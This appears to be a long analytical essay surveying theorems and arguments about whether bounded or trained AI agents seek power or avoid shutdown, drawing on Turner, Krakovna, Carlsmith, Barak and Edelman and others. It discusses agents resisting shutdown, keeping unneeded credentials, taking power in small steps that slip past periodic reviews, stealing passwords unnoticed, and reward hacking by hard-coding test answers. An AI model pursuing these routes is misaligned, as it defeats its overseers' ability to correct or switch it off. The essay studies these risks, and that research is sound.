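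In the corridor with the coin and the chest, an agent that picks at random between the two gets the chest half of the time, while an agent that takes random steps gets it once in 64 attempts. The theorem applies to the first agent, but its proof does not cover how that agent learned the way to the chest.

The best-of-k chooser is a little closer to a planner with limited computation, because it compares only k options. But it draws those options uniformly from all possible options, whereas a real planner with little time would mostly come up with short, obvious plans.

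### Why shuffling actions is different

To test the idea on a larger game than Pac-Man, Turner and Tadepalli analyse *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Learning algorithms find it hard because rewards are far apart. Turner and Tadepalli reason about the game without running new experiments.

They begin with the player's first move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. Let A contain only "down" and let B contain the other four actions. An agent that takes whichever first action has the highest reward is 4-fold retargetable from A to B, because you can swap the reward for "down" with the reward for any action in B.

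They prove the same four-to-one result for a simple learner that starts without knowing the rewards. It has 100 trials, in which it mostly repeats the action that looks best so far and occasionally tries one at random. Afterwards it always takes the best action it found. If it tries a random action on a tenth of its trials, they bound the chance that it never tries the best action at about 8%. This learner has limited experience and can settle on the wrong action, but it is reliable enough for the counting argument to work.

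However, neither agent is seeking power. Suppose "down" is the only first move that keeps the player alive. If we shuffle rewards among the actions, "down" is the best move in only one fifth of the orders, so the agent usually dies. If we shuffle rewards among the outcomes instead, "down" is the best move in most orders, just as survival is best in most orders in Pac-Man.

An agent can be highly retargetable over its actions and still tend to give up options. By the counting argument, it tends to choose from the larger set of actions, which may lead to fewer outcomes. A planner that looks only one step ahead, and whose rewards depend only on the move it makes, would be in this position. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice, because people generally want to direct a system towards results.

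### Leaving the first room

The longer analysis concerns whether the player leaves the first room when the agent's reward depends only on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if the screens that can appear only after the player leaves outnumber the rest by at least n to one, then at least n times as many shuffles of the reward function make a maximiser leave as make it stay.

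They argue informally, without counting the screens, that leaving gives access to far more of them, because the player can see more rooms, hold more combinations of items and reach more point totals. This is hard to doubt, so the weak point of the argument is the maximiser. To find the best final screen by exhaustive search, it would have to consider every sequence of 1,000 moves with five choices at each, which is about 10⁶⁹⁹ sequences and more than any computer could check.

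They therefore turn to learning algorithms and use a simpler reward, the sum of fixed values for the items the player holds at the end. Changing the agent's goal now means changing the values of the four kinds of item. The key is in the first room, and the sword, the torch and the amulet are outside it. They prove that, for a perfect maximiser, at least three times as many arrangements of positive item values favour leaving the room as favour staying, because the key's value can be swapped with that of any of the three items outside.

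DQN, or deep Q-network, is a learning algorithm from 2015 that plays Atari games. Turner and Tadepalli did not train it on these rewards but reason from the score of zero that Nair and colleagues reported for it in *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2015. That score means DQN never picked up the first key. The player needs a key to leave the room, and all the other items are outside, so DQN never picked up anything. Under the new reward function, it would again receive zero at every step, whatever values the items had. Its training would therefore go exactly as before, and it would stay in the room.

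In practice, DQN explores so poorly that no change to its goal parameter, the item values, can retarget it away from the first room.

The next algorithm is hypothetical. It can explore three more rooms and find a sword in one of them. The key and the sword have different positive values. If the trained policy stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the agent would have left to get the sword. Swapping the two values then makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli present this as a semi-formal argument. They also allow the agent to finish with both items. A perfect maximiser would then leave under any positive values, without the swap, but the swap matters for a trained policy that settles for one item.

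Go-Explore (Ecoffet et al., 2021) is much better at finding distant parts of the game. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable, since it can discover a wide range of final inventories and remember how to get back to them. They say only that it is "probably" good at exploring with these rewards, a judgement they neither prove nor test.

From there they speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable. If an agent is rewarded only for being in the starting state of the game, almost any learning algorithm would produce an agent that stays put. If the reward is moved to the state at the end of the game, most algorithms of the time would fail to learn anything useful, but a sufficiently capable one would learn to win, so moving the reward would change what its agent does.

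They suggest that this pattern extends to the real world, and that trained agents will tend to seek power once learning algorithms become good enough. They also speculate that different reward settings would give an agent different internal goals. The theorem doesn't establish either claim. It shows what follows if a training procedure is retargetable towards outcomes that require power, but not whether a given procedure is retargetable in this way.

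### What a bounded agent needs

The result can therefore hold for a bounded agent that doesn't find the best option, or even try to, but only if the agent is competent enough to reach outcomes in the larger set.

The agent's competence also affects n. The theorem works for any finite set of options, so we can include only what a particular agent knows how to do, rather than everything physically possible. Suppose surviving the ghost leads to 999 endings, but Pac-Man can find his way to only three. The guaranteed majority for survival is then three to one instead of 999 to one. If he can find only one, the guarantee is one to one, which is no majority. If he knows no way past the ghost, changing his utilities makes no difference, as with DQN.

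This fits the view that a short search weakens the prediction. An agent that cannot work out how to take control from people cannot choose the outcomes that doing so would bring. Turner and Tadepalli gave this explanation in 2022 for the lack of danger from the trained agents of the day, which they said could not learn the complex sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. They added that the incentive for optimal policies to preserve themselves had existed all along.

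But the same reasoning is little reassurance about agents that are almost able to carry out such plans. A plan that leads to a great deal of power makes many outcomes available at once, so an agent that learned to carry it out could go from having few outcomes to choose from to having very many, even if it still chose poorly. Staying switched on may also take no elaborate plan, in which case the relevant outcomes could already be available to a fairly weak agent.

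Turner and Tadepalli list several situations in which their results either don't apply or needn't worry anyone. The procedure may not be retargetable, or it may be retargetable only over actions. The agent may also share its designers' interests, in which case some power-seeking is welcome. For example, they would want a map-making robot to prevent its own deactivation. They also don't see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. This is a significant gap, since one of their reasons for going beyond the earlier theorems was that agents in the real world cannot observe everything.

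### Stopping before the answer is final

Many procedures would choose optimally if they could run forever, but a bounded agent has to stop them early. Value iteration, a standard example, starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly updates each value from the rewards and values of the states that could come next. If the initial guesses are all zero, the values after three rounds include only rewards up to three steps away, so stopping there gives the agent a lookahead depth of three.

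Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that such procedures acquire the tendency after a finite time. Let p_t be the procedure after t steps of computation, and suppose it approaches some final procedure p as t grows. If p favours B over A by n to one in the sense of the theorem, they expect that under "rather mild conditions" there is a time T after which every p_t does too. Random starting values would then stop mattering after T. They have not proved this or spelled out the conditions.

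The conditions would have to deal with ties. Suppose a procedure gradually turns into the satisficer with a threshold of 3, but always gives death a slightly better than even chance in the four orders that end up tied. At every finite time, death is more likely in four orders and survival in two, so the count is right only in the limit. Without ties, the conjecture is easy to verify for any single finite orbit, because its finitely many strict preferences all settle eventually. Finding one time T that works for every reward function is harder, since some come arbitrarily close to a tie.

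Even a proof would leave the size of T unknown. Six rounds of value iteration are enough to find the chest in the corridor, but for a plan with thousands of steps, T could easily exceed any planning budget the agent will ever have.

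## What do the results say about a policy produced by training?

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem counts the settings of a goal parameter, but a training run uses only one setting, which a designer chose for a reason. Training also adjusts a neural network only until it does well on the reward function in the situations it meets, and the network may behave quite differently elsewhere. Turner and colleagues left extending their results from optimal policies to learned ones for future work.

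In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to extend the results to trained policies. They asked which goals an agent could have learned, given its behavior in training, and which action would best serve most of those goals in a new situation where the agent can shut down.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal that works like a reward function but may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so running to the end is optimal whether the reward is for getting the coin or for reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to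 the end, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

Krakovna and Kramar infer that if a goal fits the training, it still fits after you shuffle the rewards of states the agent never visited, because training doesn't constrain those rewards. That inference is only safe if the agent could not have reached those states during training. Suppose it kept passing a door that led to them. Shuffling might put a large reward behind the door that the agent could collect repeatedly. Walking past the door would then have been a mistake, so the shuffled goal would no longer fit.

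In Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown setting, the agent is in a new state. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to more new states but never back to familiar ones. All rewards are zero or positive. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward once, but it can keep returning to some of the other states forever. For each of these recurrent states, they define a discounted visit count V, in which a visit counts as 1 on the first step, γ on the second, γ² on the third, and so on.

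Suppose V is greater than 1 for some recurrent state, and the agent's goal makes shutdown optimal. The shutdown reward must then be larger than that state's reward, because otherwise the agent would do better by visiting the state repeatedly. If you swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the larger one V times, so shutdown is no longer optimal. Each such state provides a different swap. With n of them, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, by the counting theorem for retargetable procedures.

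### A robot in a new building

Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in a warehouse and then move it to a new building. The robot can shut down or enter one of three one-way corridors, each ending in a room where it can stay forever. The rooms are 1, 5 and 30 steps away, and only the rooms and the shutdown state carry reward. If the robot reaches a room on step k and stays there, V is γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ).

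| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, room 1 step away | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| V, room 5 steps away | 0.125 | 6.6 | 96 |
| V, room 30 steps away | almost 0 | 0.47 | 75 |
| Rooms with V above 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Guaranteed share avoiding shutdown | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

These shares are minimums. Suppose the shutdown state and the three rooms have rewards of 100, 5, 2 and 1 in some order. The robot's behaviour in the warehouse fits all 24 orders equally well. With γ at 0.9, it avoids shutdown in 18 of them. In the other six, shutdown is worth 100 and the best alternative is worth at most 5 × 10 = 50, when the nearest room has the reward of 5. With γ at 0.99, the robot avoids shutdown in all 24 orders, because a room with a reward of 5 is worth at least 370.

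That last result depends on giving the shutdown reward only once. In the model Turner and colleagues use, an agent that shuts down keeps receiving the same reward forever. A shutdown reward of 100 would then total 10,000 after discounting at γ = 0.99, and the robot would shut down in six of the 24 orders.

### Must the agent still be optimal?

Krakovna and Kramar assume in their proof that the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned, but not that it is optimal for the training reward in new situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their result as replacing the idealisation of optimality with that of training-compatibility. This is a little generous, since the proof relies on both.

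A short lookahead weakens the guarantee. With γ at 0.99 and a lookahead depth of three, the robot finds only the nearest room and counts three visits to it, so V is about 2.97 for that room and zero for the others. The guaranteed share falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The robot needs a depth of 6 before the second room counts and 31 before the third does. In the example with 24 orders, the three-step planner avoids shutdown in 16 and an optimal agent in all 24. A one-step planner sees at most one visit, so there is no guarantee, and it avoids shutdown in 12.

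In this example, bounded search weakens the prediction but doesn't remove it. To avoid shutdown, the robot only has to find that it can enter the nearest room and stay there.

The other strong assumption is that training is equally likely to produce each goal in the compatible set. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls this assumption Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward and makes clear that the conclusion about likely behaviour depends on it. Suppose instead that training makes each of the six orders with 100 on shutdown nine times as likely as each of the other 18. With γ at 0.9, the chance that the robot avoids shutdown falls from 75% to 25%, although the set of compatible goals is the same.

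Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal and the requirement that rewards are never negative among the assumptions they would like to see relaxed. If the rooms had negative rewards, an agent that stayed in them would receive a negative reward repeatedly, and shutdown could easily be better. The argument also doesn't cover a goal that assigns zero to every new state, because the agent is then indifferent.

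Thorstad doubts that misgeneralisation would be severe enough to support predictions of catastrophe. He argues that its range narrows as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, and that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. Part of his evidence is that language models can explain why the mistakes in those examples are mistakes. That shows that a model understands the intended goal, but it is weaker evidence about how the model will act. However, broader training does leave fewer states unvisited, and Krakovna and Kramar's swaps require unvisited states.

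A learning error can also lead an agent to avoid shutdown, and this argument doesn't depend on counting the goals that favor doing so. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose designers want it to shut down. If the agent confuses the usefulness of steps towards shutdown with reward, it may stay on so that it can keep collecting credit for taking them. An agent that was optimal for the designers' goal would switch itself off.

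### Reward as a training signal

Turner himself makes a more basic objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that we shouldn't expect a trained agent to care mainly about its reward. A later edit limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's weights directly in response to rewards, making some actions more likely in similar situations. The network may never represent the reward.

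His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has never reinforced thoughts about pressing it.

Turner also argues that the convergence proofs he cited in his exchange with Ngo assume far more exploration than any real agent does. Value iteration, for instance, will eventually pass the value of a large reward on the other side of the world back to the agent's current state, but a real learner that has never come across the reward gets no such update. He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. If the agent gets a reward when, and only when, it reaches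 a red object, training selects equally strongly for reaching red objects.

This undermines one use of the earlier theorems. We can't take a reward function, find that its optimal policy avoids shutdown, and conclude that an agent trained on it will do the same. But the theorems could still apply to the goals the network develops. Turner's essay itself relies on instrumental convergence when it argues that a robot that cares about tidying would refuse to press the button if it foresaw that doing so would make it care about the button instead. His collaborator Quintin Pope adds that such a robot would probably want control of the button to protect its values, so it would seek power even though it wasn't seeking reward.

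Krakovna and Kramar cite the essay and accept that the agent may not optimise its training reward. But Turner told Krakovna that their result was unlikely to describe real networks, because they still assume the network learns some reward-like goal that fits its training. He pointed to a network trained to find cheese in mazes that always had the cheese in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. Most reward functions that fit the training assign arbitrary values to the new mazes and would lead to neither behaviour. A theory that treats the learned goal as a random draw from these functions therefore gives almost no probability to what the network did.

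Krakovna agreed that the compatible set can't predict behaviour in general, but said it can still predict power-seeking because staying on serves so many of the goals in the set. That reply works if most of the goals that training is likely to produce also favour staying on. Counting the goals in the set can't establish this, as the robot with unequal odds illustrates. Turner's alternative, that networks come to pursue things closely associated with past rewards, did better on the maze, but he had no formal version of it and so couldn't derive a comparable theorem.

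Turner defended his essay again in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. Language models often find unintended ways to score well, such as hard-coding the expected answers to software tests. He distinguishes this from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, which he says researchers have hardly ever observed. But he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Training can then reinforce their thoughts about reward.

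### When an agent that accepts shutdown keeps doing so

We don't have to guess an agent's goal if we already know how it behaves. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one. Krakovna and Kramar's robot moves somewhere entirely new, so both papers can be right.

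Their first theorem covers near-optimal policies for a known reward function. A policy is ε-optimal if its value from every state is less than ε below the best possible. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches shutdown within N steps on average.

To compare environments, Gunter and colleagues first compare their states. Two states are close if each action gives similar rewards in both and leads to similar next states. The formula is

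d(s, s′) = max over actions of [c_R × difference in reward + c_T × distance between the distributions of next states]

The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. The second distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution of next states into the other, where moving probability between two states takes more work the further apart they are under d. Because this definition of d is recursive, d also reflects differences that appear many steps later. To get the distance between two environments, you match every state in each with its nearest counterpart in the other and take the largest distance between matched states.

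The theorem is that for any (N, ε)-safe environment, there is a distance δ such that every environment within δ of it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that no other state in the new environment is too similar to shutdown. Policies within ε/2 of optimal in the new environment therefore shut down in at most N + 1 steps on average.

Gunter and colleagues show why the proviso is needed with an example of a state in which the agent "plays dead". Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping from this state at each step. The state is so similar to shutdown that replacing shutdown with it barely changes the environment by their measure, yet an optimal agent will keep trying to escape and eventually succeed. They call this deceptive, but their construction redirects every path to shutdown into the look-alike state, so the agent has no way to shut down.

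This theorem requires near-optimal behaviour. The three-step planner in the corridor missed 9 units of reward, so ε would have to exceed 9 to include it. The theorem would then apply only if every policy with a loss below ε led to shutdown in the original environment, including many that are bad in different ways. Gunter and colleagues consider near-optimality extremely unlikely for real-world goals, though perhaps achievable in a game such as chess.

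Their second theorem does not assume an optimal policy or a reward function. It applies to a fixed policy, such as a language model whose weights no longer change. Each state includes an embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent its input, and each action is a token, the next piece of text the model produces. The distance between environments now depends on how far the embeddings move, how sharply the model's output can change in response, and how much the transition probabilities change.

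For small enough changes, the theorem limits how much the probability of eventually shutting down can fall per unit of distance. With one shutdown state, the limit is L(1 + L), where L = 1/(1 − λ) and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the agent tends to take longer to shut down. If there is one other state and the agent has a 10% chance of shutting down at each step, λ is 0.9 and the limit is 110. A change of 0.0001 can then reduce the probability by at most about 0.011, if it is small enough for the theorem to apply. If the chance is 1% per step, the limit is 10,100. The same change then has a maximum reduction of about 1.01, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

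Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful. "Eventually" is also a weak standard, because an agent can resist shutdown for a long time and still meet it. Adding a tiny chance of shutdown to every step makes any agent safe by this definition. The theorem also requires the policy to stay fixed, so it doesn't cover further training.

The guarantee also becomes harder to obtain as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two are likely to be further apart. The guarantee is easier to obtain for a less capable model that can't tell them apart, whether or not it is good at pursuing a goal.

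## Must an agent discover a long, elaborate plan before it seeks power?

The delivery robot could avoid shutdown by entering the nearest room and staying there, which even a three-step planner can work out. A power grab would presumably need a much longer series of correct actions, and an agent with a small planning budget (the total computation it can spend searching for a plan) may never find that series, whatever its goals.

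### The cost of searching

Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions at each step, and only one sequence of 20 actions would give it control of a large company. There are 10²⁰ sequences of that length. A computer that checks a billion of them a second would take about 3,200 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times as fast would take about three years, but if the plan had 23 steps instead of 20, it would take about 3,200 years again.

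Prediction errors also build up. If the agent's predictions are again right 90% of the time at each step, it foresees all 20 steps correctly only 12% of the time. It could therefore reject the one plan that works or choose a plan that fails.

### Why planning further may not help

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that more computation might not solve the problem of long-term planning. They accept that somebody may build AI systems that plan over years, but doubt that this would give the systems a large advantage. Many real situations are so sensitive to small differences that forecasts become less accurate further into the future, until a sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Complex weather models, for example, clearly outperform simple ones over short periods but lose that advantage over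 longer ones.

A plan to take over the world might involve founding many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret, and it would depend on forecasts far into the future. Barak and Edelman compare such a plan to sacrificing a queen in chess, where the only justification may be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. They think the real world is too unpredictable for such trees to be much use. They expect "greedy" strategies, in which each step makes measurable progress, to work better.

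Barak and Edelman expect most of the benefit of AI to come from systems with short-term goals, such as writing software or designing a bridge, because people can judge the results quickly. A power-seeking AI that plans for the long term would also have to defeat people who use these systems, which is harder than defeating people without them.

Long plans are also hard to learn through training. Suppose a system receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish about 12% of 20-step tasks but only 0.003% of 100-step tasks, so it rarely gets any reward to learn from on long tasks. Unlike the game-playing system AlphaZero, an agent in the real world can't return to an earlier point and try something different.

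Barak and Edelman expect developers to train many powerful systems on short-term objectives, and they doubt that this would reliably produce long-term goals. Their example is the language model GPT-3, which learned to predict one word at a time. If it were trying to maximise its accuracy over a whole passage, it could write "blah" repeatedly, scoring badly at first but then predicting every later "blah" easily. It doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

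Together, these points make a strong case that a bounded agent won't take over the world through a long, intricate strategy. Some of the evidence is weak, though. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which the heads of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average on an army cognitive test, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They infer that long-range decisions depend less on processing information. But companies don't choose their leaders by test score, and the test measures only some of the abilities that help people plan.

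A small advantage in forecasting can also decide a contest. A trader who can foresee prices one day further ahead than everyone else doesn't need to know next year's prices. People also may not be able to get the benefits of long-term systems without the risks. Barak and Edelman suggest that engineers might extract useful short-term components from these systems, but Edelman, commenting as benedelman, agreed that this would probably be extremely hard.

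### What subgoals save, and who supplies them

The 3,200-year figure is based on a blind search, which few planners use. Somebody planning a trip to Tokyo, for example, chooses a flight and then works out how to get to the airport.

Suppose the agent knows three intermediate states that a successful 20-step plan passes through, after steps 5, 10 and 15. It can then search each five-step stage separately. Each stage has 100,000 possible sequences, so all four need about 400,000 evaluations instead of 10²⁰. At a billion evaluations a second, the search takes less than a thousandth of a second.

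The agent doesn't need to know exactly which intermediate states to aim for. Suppose it has 1,000 candidates for each of the three points, and one successful plan passes through a candidate at every point. It can try all five-step sequences from the start, note which candidates they reach, and search again from each of those. This takes at most about 300 million evaluations, or a third of a second.

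Both calculations assume that how the agent reached a subgoal makes no difference later. That is often false for a power grab. An administrator's password is much less useful if the administrator has noticed the theft, so the subgoal has to be to get the password without being noticed, which is harder to predict.

People would also try to stop the agent. If they have 10 possible responses to each of its actions, searching the four stages takes only about 40 seconds. Predicting which response people will choose is harder, so Barak and Edelman's point about unpredictability still applies.

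Most of the reduction in search comes from having a short list of subgoals. If a designer or user supplies the list, people have already done the hardest part of the search. The list can also come from training, which teaches the agent which states tend to be useful, as with the learned value of the key in the corridor, or possibly from human writing. Without a list, the first stage could end in 100,000 different states, each a possible start for the next stage, and the total is again 10²⁰.

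OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. The agents got no reward for handling objects, but the hiders learned to take a ramp into their room and lock it in place before the seekers could use it. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), cites this as a rudimentary case of learning that resources are useful, but notes that it isn't clear how much planning the agents did. Repeated play could have taught them to control the ramp even if they never worked out a complete plan.

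Subgoals make modest power-seeking much easier, because ordinary tasks can teach an agent that money, access and equipment are useful. They make a power grab easier only if the agent has subgoals that lead to control over people. Ordinary training gives little feedback on which subgoals do that, since it doesn't include successful power grabs.

### Gains that take one step

Some gains in power need hardly any search. An agent with 10 possible actions has to compare only 10 options to find that it can keep a login credential after finishing a task, or decline to end a process. Carlsmith similarly points out that most people don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

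Like the key in the corridor, though, a credential may become useful only later. If its first use is eight steps away, a planner that looks three steps ahead and has no learned values finds no advantage in keeping it. It might keep the credential anyway because handing it back takes an extra action and brings no reward, but that is closer to carelessness than to power-seeking. It is easier to explain why such a planner would decline to end a process that will produce a reward at the next step.

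These cases support the prediction of modest power-seeking, but usually not the prediction of a power grab, because one extra credential doesn't give an agent control over many people. The exception is an agent that already runs something important. An AI in charge of a country's electricity supply could take a great deal of control by ignoring its next instruction. It would need no elaborate plan, because people would already have given it the position.

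### Plans that somebody has already written

An agent can also recall a plan instead of discovering one. A chess player who has memorised an opening can play a long series of good moves without working any of them out. Language models learn from text that includes instructions for copying files to another server or changing access permissions. People have tested many of these instructions, and an agent that remembers them can avoid a search that grows tenfold with every step. Recall therefore makes modest gains in power much easier.

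Plans for taking over the world have also been published, and Barak and Edelman point to several. But nobody has carried them out, and an agent would still have to work out how to follow an instruction such as "win political campaigns in several countries". Even a detailed plan has to fit the current situation. If each of 20 recalled steps has a 95% chance of still working, independently of the others, the whole plan has about a 36% chance of working.

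An agent that notices a failed step can often repair it with a short search. This helps less in a power grab, because one failure may alert people who can switch the agent off.

An agent can attempt a power grab without a good plan. It might follow a scenario from its training data that it cannot properly evaluate. The ability to recall such scenarios therefore gives some support to the prediction that a computationally limited agent could attempt a power grab, but much less to the prediction that it would succeed. It does not establish how often a model of human behaviour would propose such a plan.

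### Gains that add up without a plan

Barak and Edelman count picking stocks for the highest return next week as a short-term goal. Suppose a trading agent that never looks more than a week ahead earns 1% a week and reinvests everything. If the opportunities last, its funds double in about 70 weeks and grow about 177-fold in ten years. Unpredictable events can easily ruin a fixed plan with many steps that depend on one another, but they are less of a problem for an agent that takes small gains as they appear.

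People can take the gains back, though. If an agent picks up 20 unnecessary credentials a month, and a monthly review revokes half of those it holds, it will never have more than 40. An agent that considers only immediate gains will also refuse any temporary loss, such as giving up access now to earn trust that it could exploit later.

The accumulation of small gains supports the prediction that agents will repeatedly seek modest amounts of power. It doesn't directly support the prediction of a power grab, because an agent that never considers the total isn't trying to take control on a large scale. People could still lose control if enough small gains built up.

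Accumulation can also make a deliberate power grab short enough to plan. If an agent has gradually acquired enough money and access that only five steps remain, it has 100,000 sequences to check instead of 10²⁰. Similarly, the three-step planner in the corridor came within range of the chest once it had moved past the key.

### How much planning Carlsmith's argument needs

Carlsmith's report sets out an argument with six premises, all about events by 2070:

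- It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with the relevant abilities.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to use.
- Some systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
- This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
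- That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He first put the overall probability at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

The systems he has in mind outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They are also capable of agentic planning, which means they use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they have strategic awareness, which means those models represent fairly accurately what gaining or keeping power would lead to. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

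Neither agentic planning nor strategic awareness requires a long plan. An agentic planner can have short-term objectives and doesn't have to plan all the time, and planning a single action is enough. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as an agentic planner but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as an agentic planner if it isn't choosing its words to bring about some result.

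An agent with strategic awareness can know that power would help it without knowing how to get it. Tarsney's result about absolute power leaves the same gap. The gap is tiny when gaining power takes one step and large when it takes 20. Carlsmith's requirement of advanced capability closes part of the gap, but a system could meet that requirement by excelling at scientific research and still be poor at planning a takeover.

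Whether power-seeking requires a long, elaborate plan affects how likely an agent is to overlook it. Carlsmith imagines a system that manages an electrical grid and wrongly plans to supply only one of two towns, but never considers acquiring resources or resisting human control. He accepts that such a system is possible but suspects it would be hard to build, because it would have to keep overlooking something useful that it was able to recognise.

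This underestimates how many long plans a bounded search misses. An agent that checks a trillion of the 10²⁰ sequences examines only one in 100 million, so it will probably miss any particular plan. Carlsmith's worry is stronger for one-step gains, which almost any search would find, so designers would have to train the agent to ignore or reject them.

Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention planning. If a system reliably brings about some result in many circumstances, and its behaviour generalises to a new situation where power would help, we should expect it to seek power there. This argument relies heavily on that generalisation, and Carlsmith acknowledges that it is weaker if training has selected against visible power-seeking. It also leaves open whether learned habits would include a tendency to seek power.

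In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith treats the search for a plan as a separate condition. An AI may understand its situation well and still never consider a "rogue" option, meaning a problematic and unintended way of gaining or keeping power. He judged that AI agents at the time already planned and acted on their plans, at least in weak forms, but found it harder to tell whether they considered rogue options.

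The essay's argument also requires an agent that keeps to its plan and cares about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not have time to break into other computers and use them. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* gives the example of an agent with five minutes to fetch coffee, which can't take over the world in that time.

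According to Carlsmith, much of the classic writing on AI risk focuses on a superintelligence that could take over the world easily and by many routes. That assumption makes the search for a plan much shorter. If one in a million of the 10²⁰ sequences worked, a blind search would find one after about a million attempts on average. The search would take longer for an agent with only a small advantage over people, because successful plans would be much rarer.

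The premise about a trillion dollars of damage could therefore be true with little planning, since many modest gains by many systems could add up to that much. But the premise about disempowerment requires a very capable planner, many easy routes to power, or failures in many systems at once. Carlsmith describes a case in which several AI systems independently stop following instructions, without cooperating or expecting help from one another. None of them needs a plan for taking over the world, but the failures have to come close together, because if they are years apart, people have time to correct one system before the next one fails.

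## Are options and resources worth more to an agent that cannot plan ahead?

An agent with limited computation for planning will fail to find most long plans. It may still want money, access and open options, perhaps more than a better planner would, because it can't work out in advance which of them it will need.

### Power as a rule of thumb

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made one version of this argument in a comment on Turner's post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. She suggested modelling the world as a random network of states joined by one-way links, in which a powerful state is one with paths to most other states. She claimed that small changes to the network would rarely cut such a state off, because it would have many routes around a missing link. Gaining power would then be more robust to errors in an agent's model than taking a more direct path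 to its goal.

For example, suppose each link on an agent's map has a 10% chance of not existing. A direct route of three links works 73% of the time. The agent could instead take one link to a hub, from which three separate two-link routes lead to the goal. If it can turn back whenever it finds a link missing, it succeeds 89% of the time. An agent with a perfect map would not need the hub when the direct route was intact. The 89% figure assumes that the routes fail independently. Kosoy offered her claim as a possible improvement to the theory and did not prove it.

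Turner's post includes an example in which most optimal agents pass up power. An agent can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. It can still go to college after trade school, so trade school leaves more careers open. But if every ranking of the careers is equally likely, two-thirds of optimal agents prefer a college career, and they go straight to college because they already know which career suits them best.

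Another reader cited Kosoy's remark and argued that a less far-sighted agent would do better by seeking power. Turner conceded in reply that power is a good heuristic for an agent with a short lookahead.

His example can illustrate why. Suppose each career has a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent can't compare careers until it has finished trade school or started college. College then offers the better of two careers, worth 2/3 on average, and trade school offers the best of three, worth 3/4 on average. If the detour reduces the payoff very little, this agent always goes to trade school, whereas an optimal agent does so a third of the time.

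In this case, a computational limit strengthens the tendency to seek power. But the agent still has to know that trade school leaves college open, and be able to compare the careers later.

### Being ready for surprises

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, give a fuller account of why an agent that can't foresee everything would want power. They separate three meanings of the word:

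- Resource control power is the ability to control things that matter to humanity, such as money, raw materials and other people's decisions.
- Goal robust power is being well placed to achieve a particular goal in a wide range of circumstances.
- Goal agnostic power is being well placed to achieve many different goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has.

Two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has enough money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, the one with the money can still catch the flight. The money gives that person the power to reach the same goal by changing plans when the first one fails.

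Options and resources matter more when you can work out less of your plan in advance. If you want a sandwich and have the ingredients at home, you can foresee every step and don't need spare resources. If you want a job in technology several years from now, you might study computer science without knowing which company you will apply to. The degree will still be useful if one of those companies goes bankrupt. Similarly, chess players try to control the centre early in the game, when they can't calculate how it will end, and calculate specific moves when few pieces remain.

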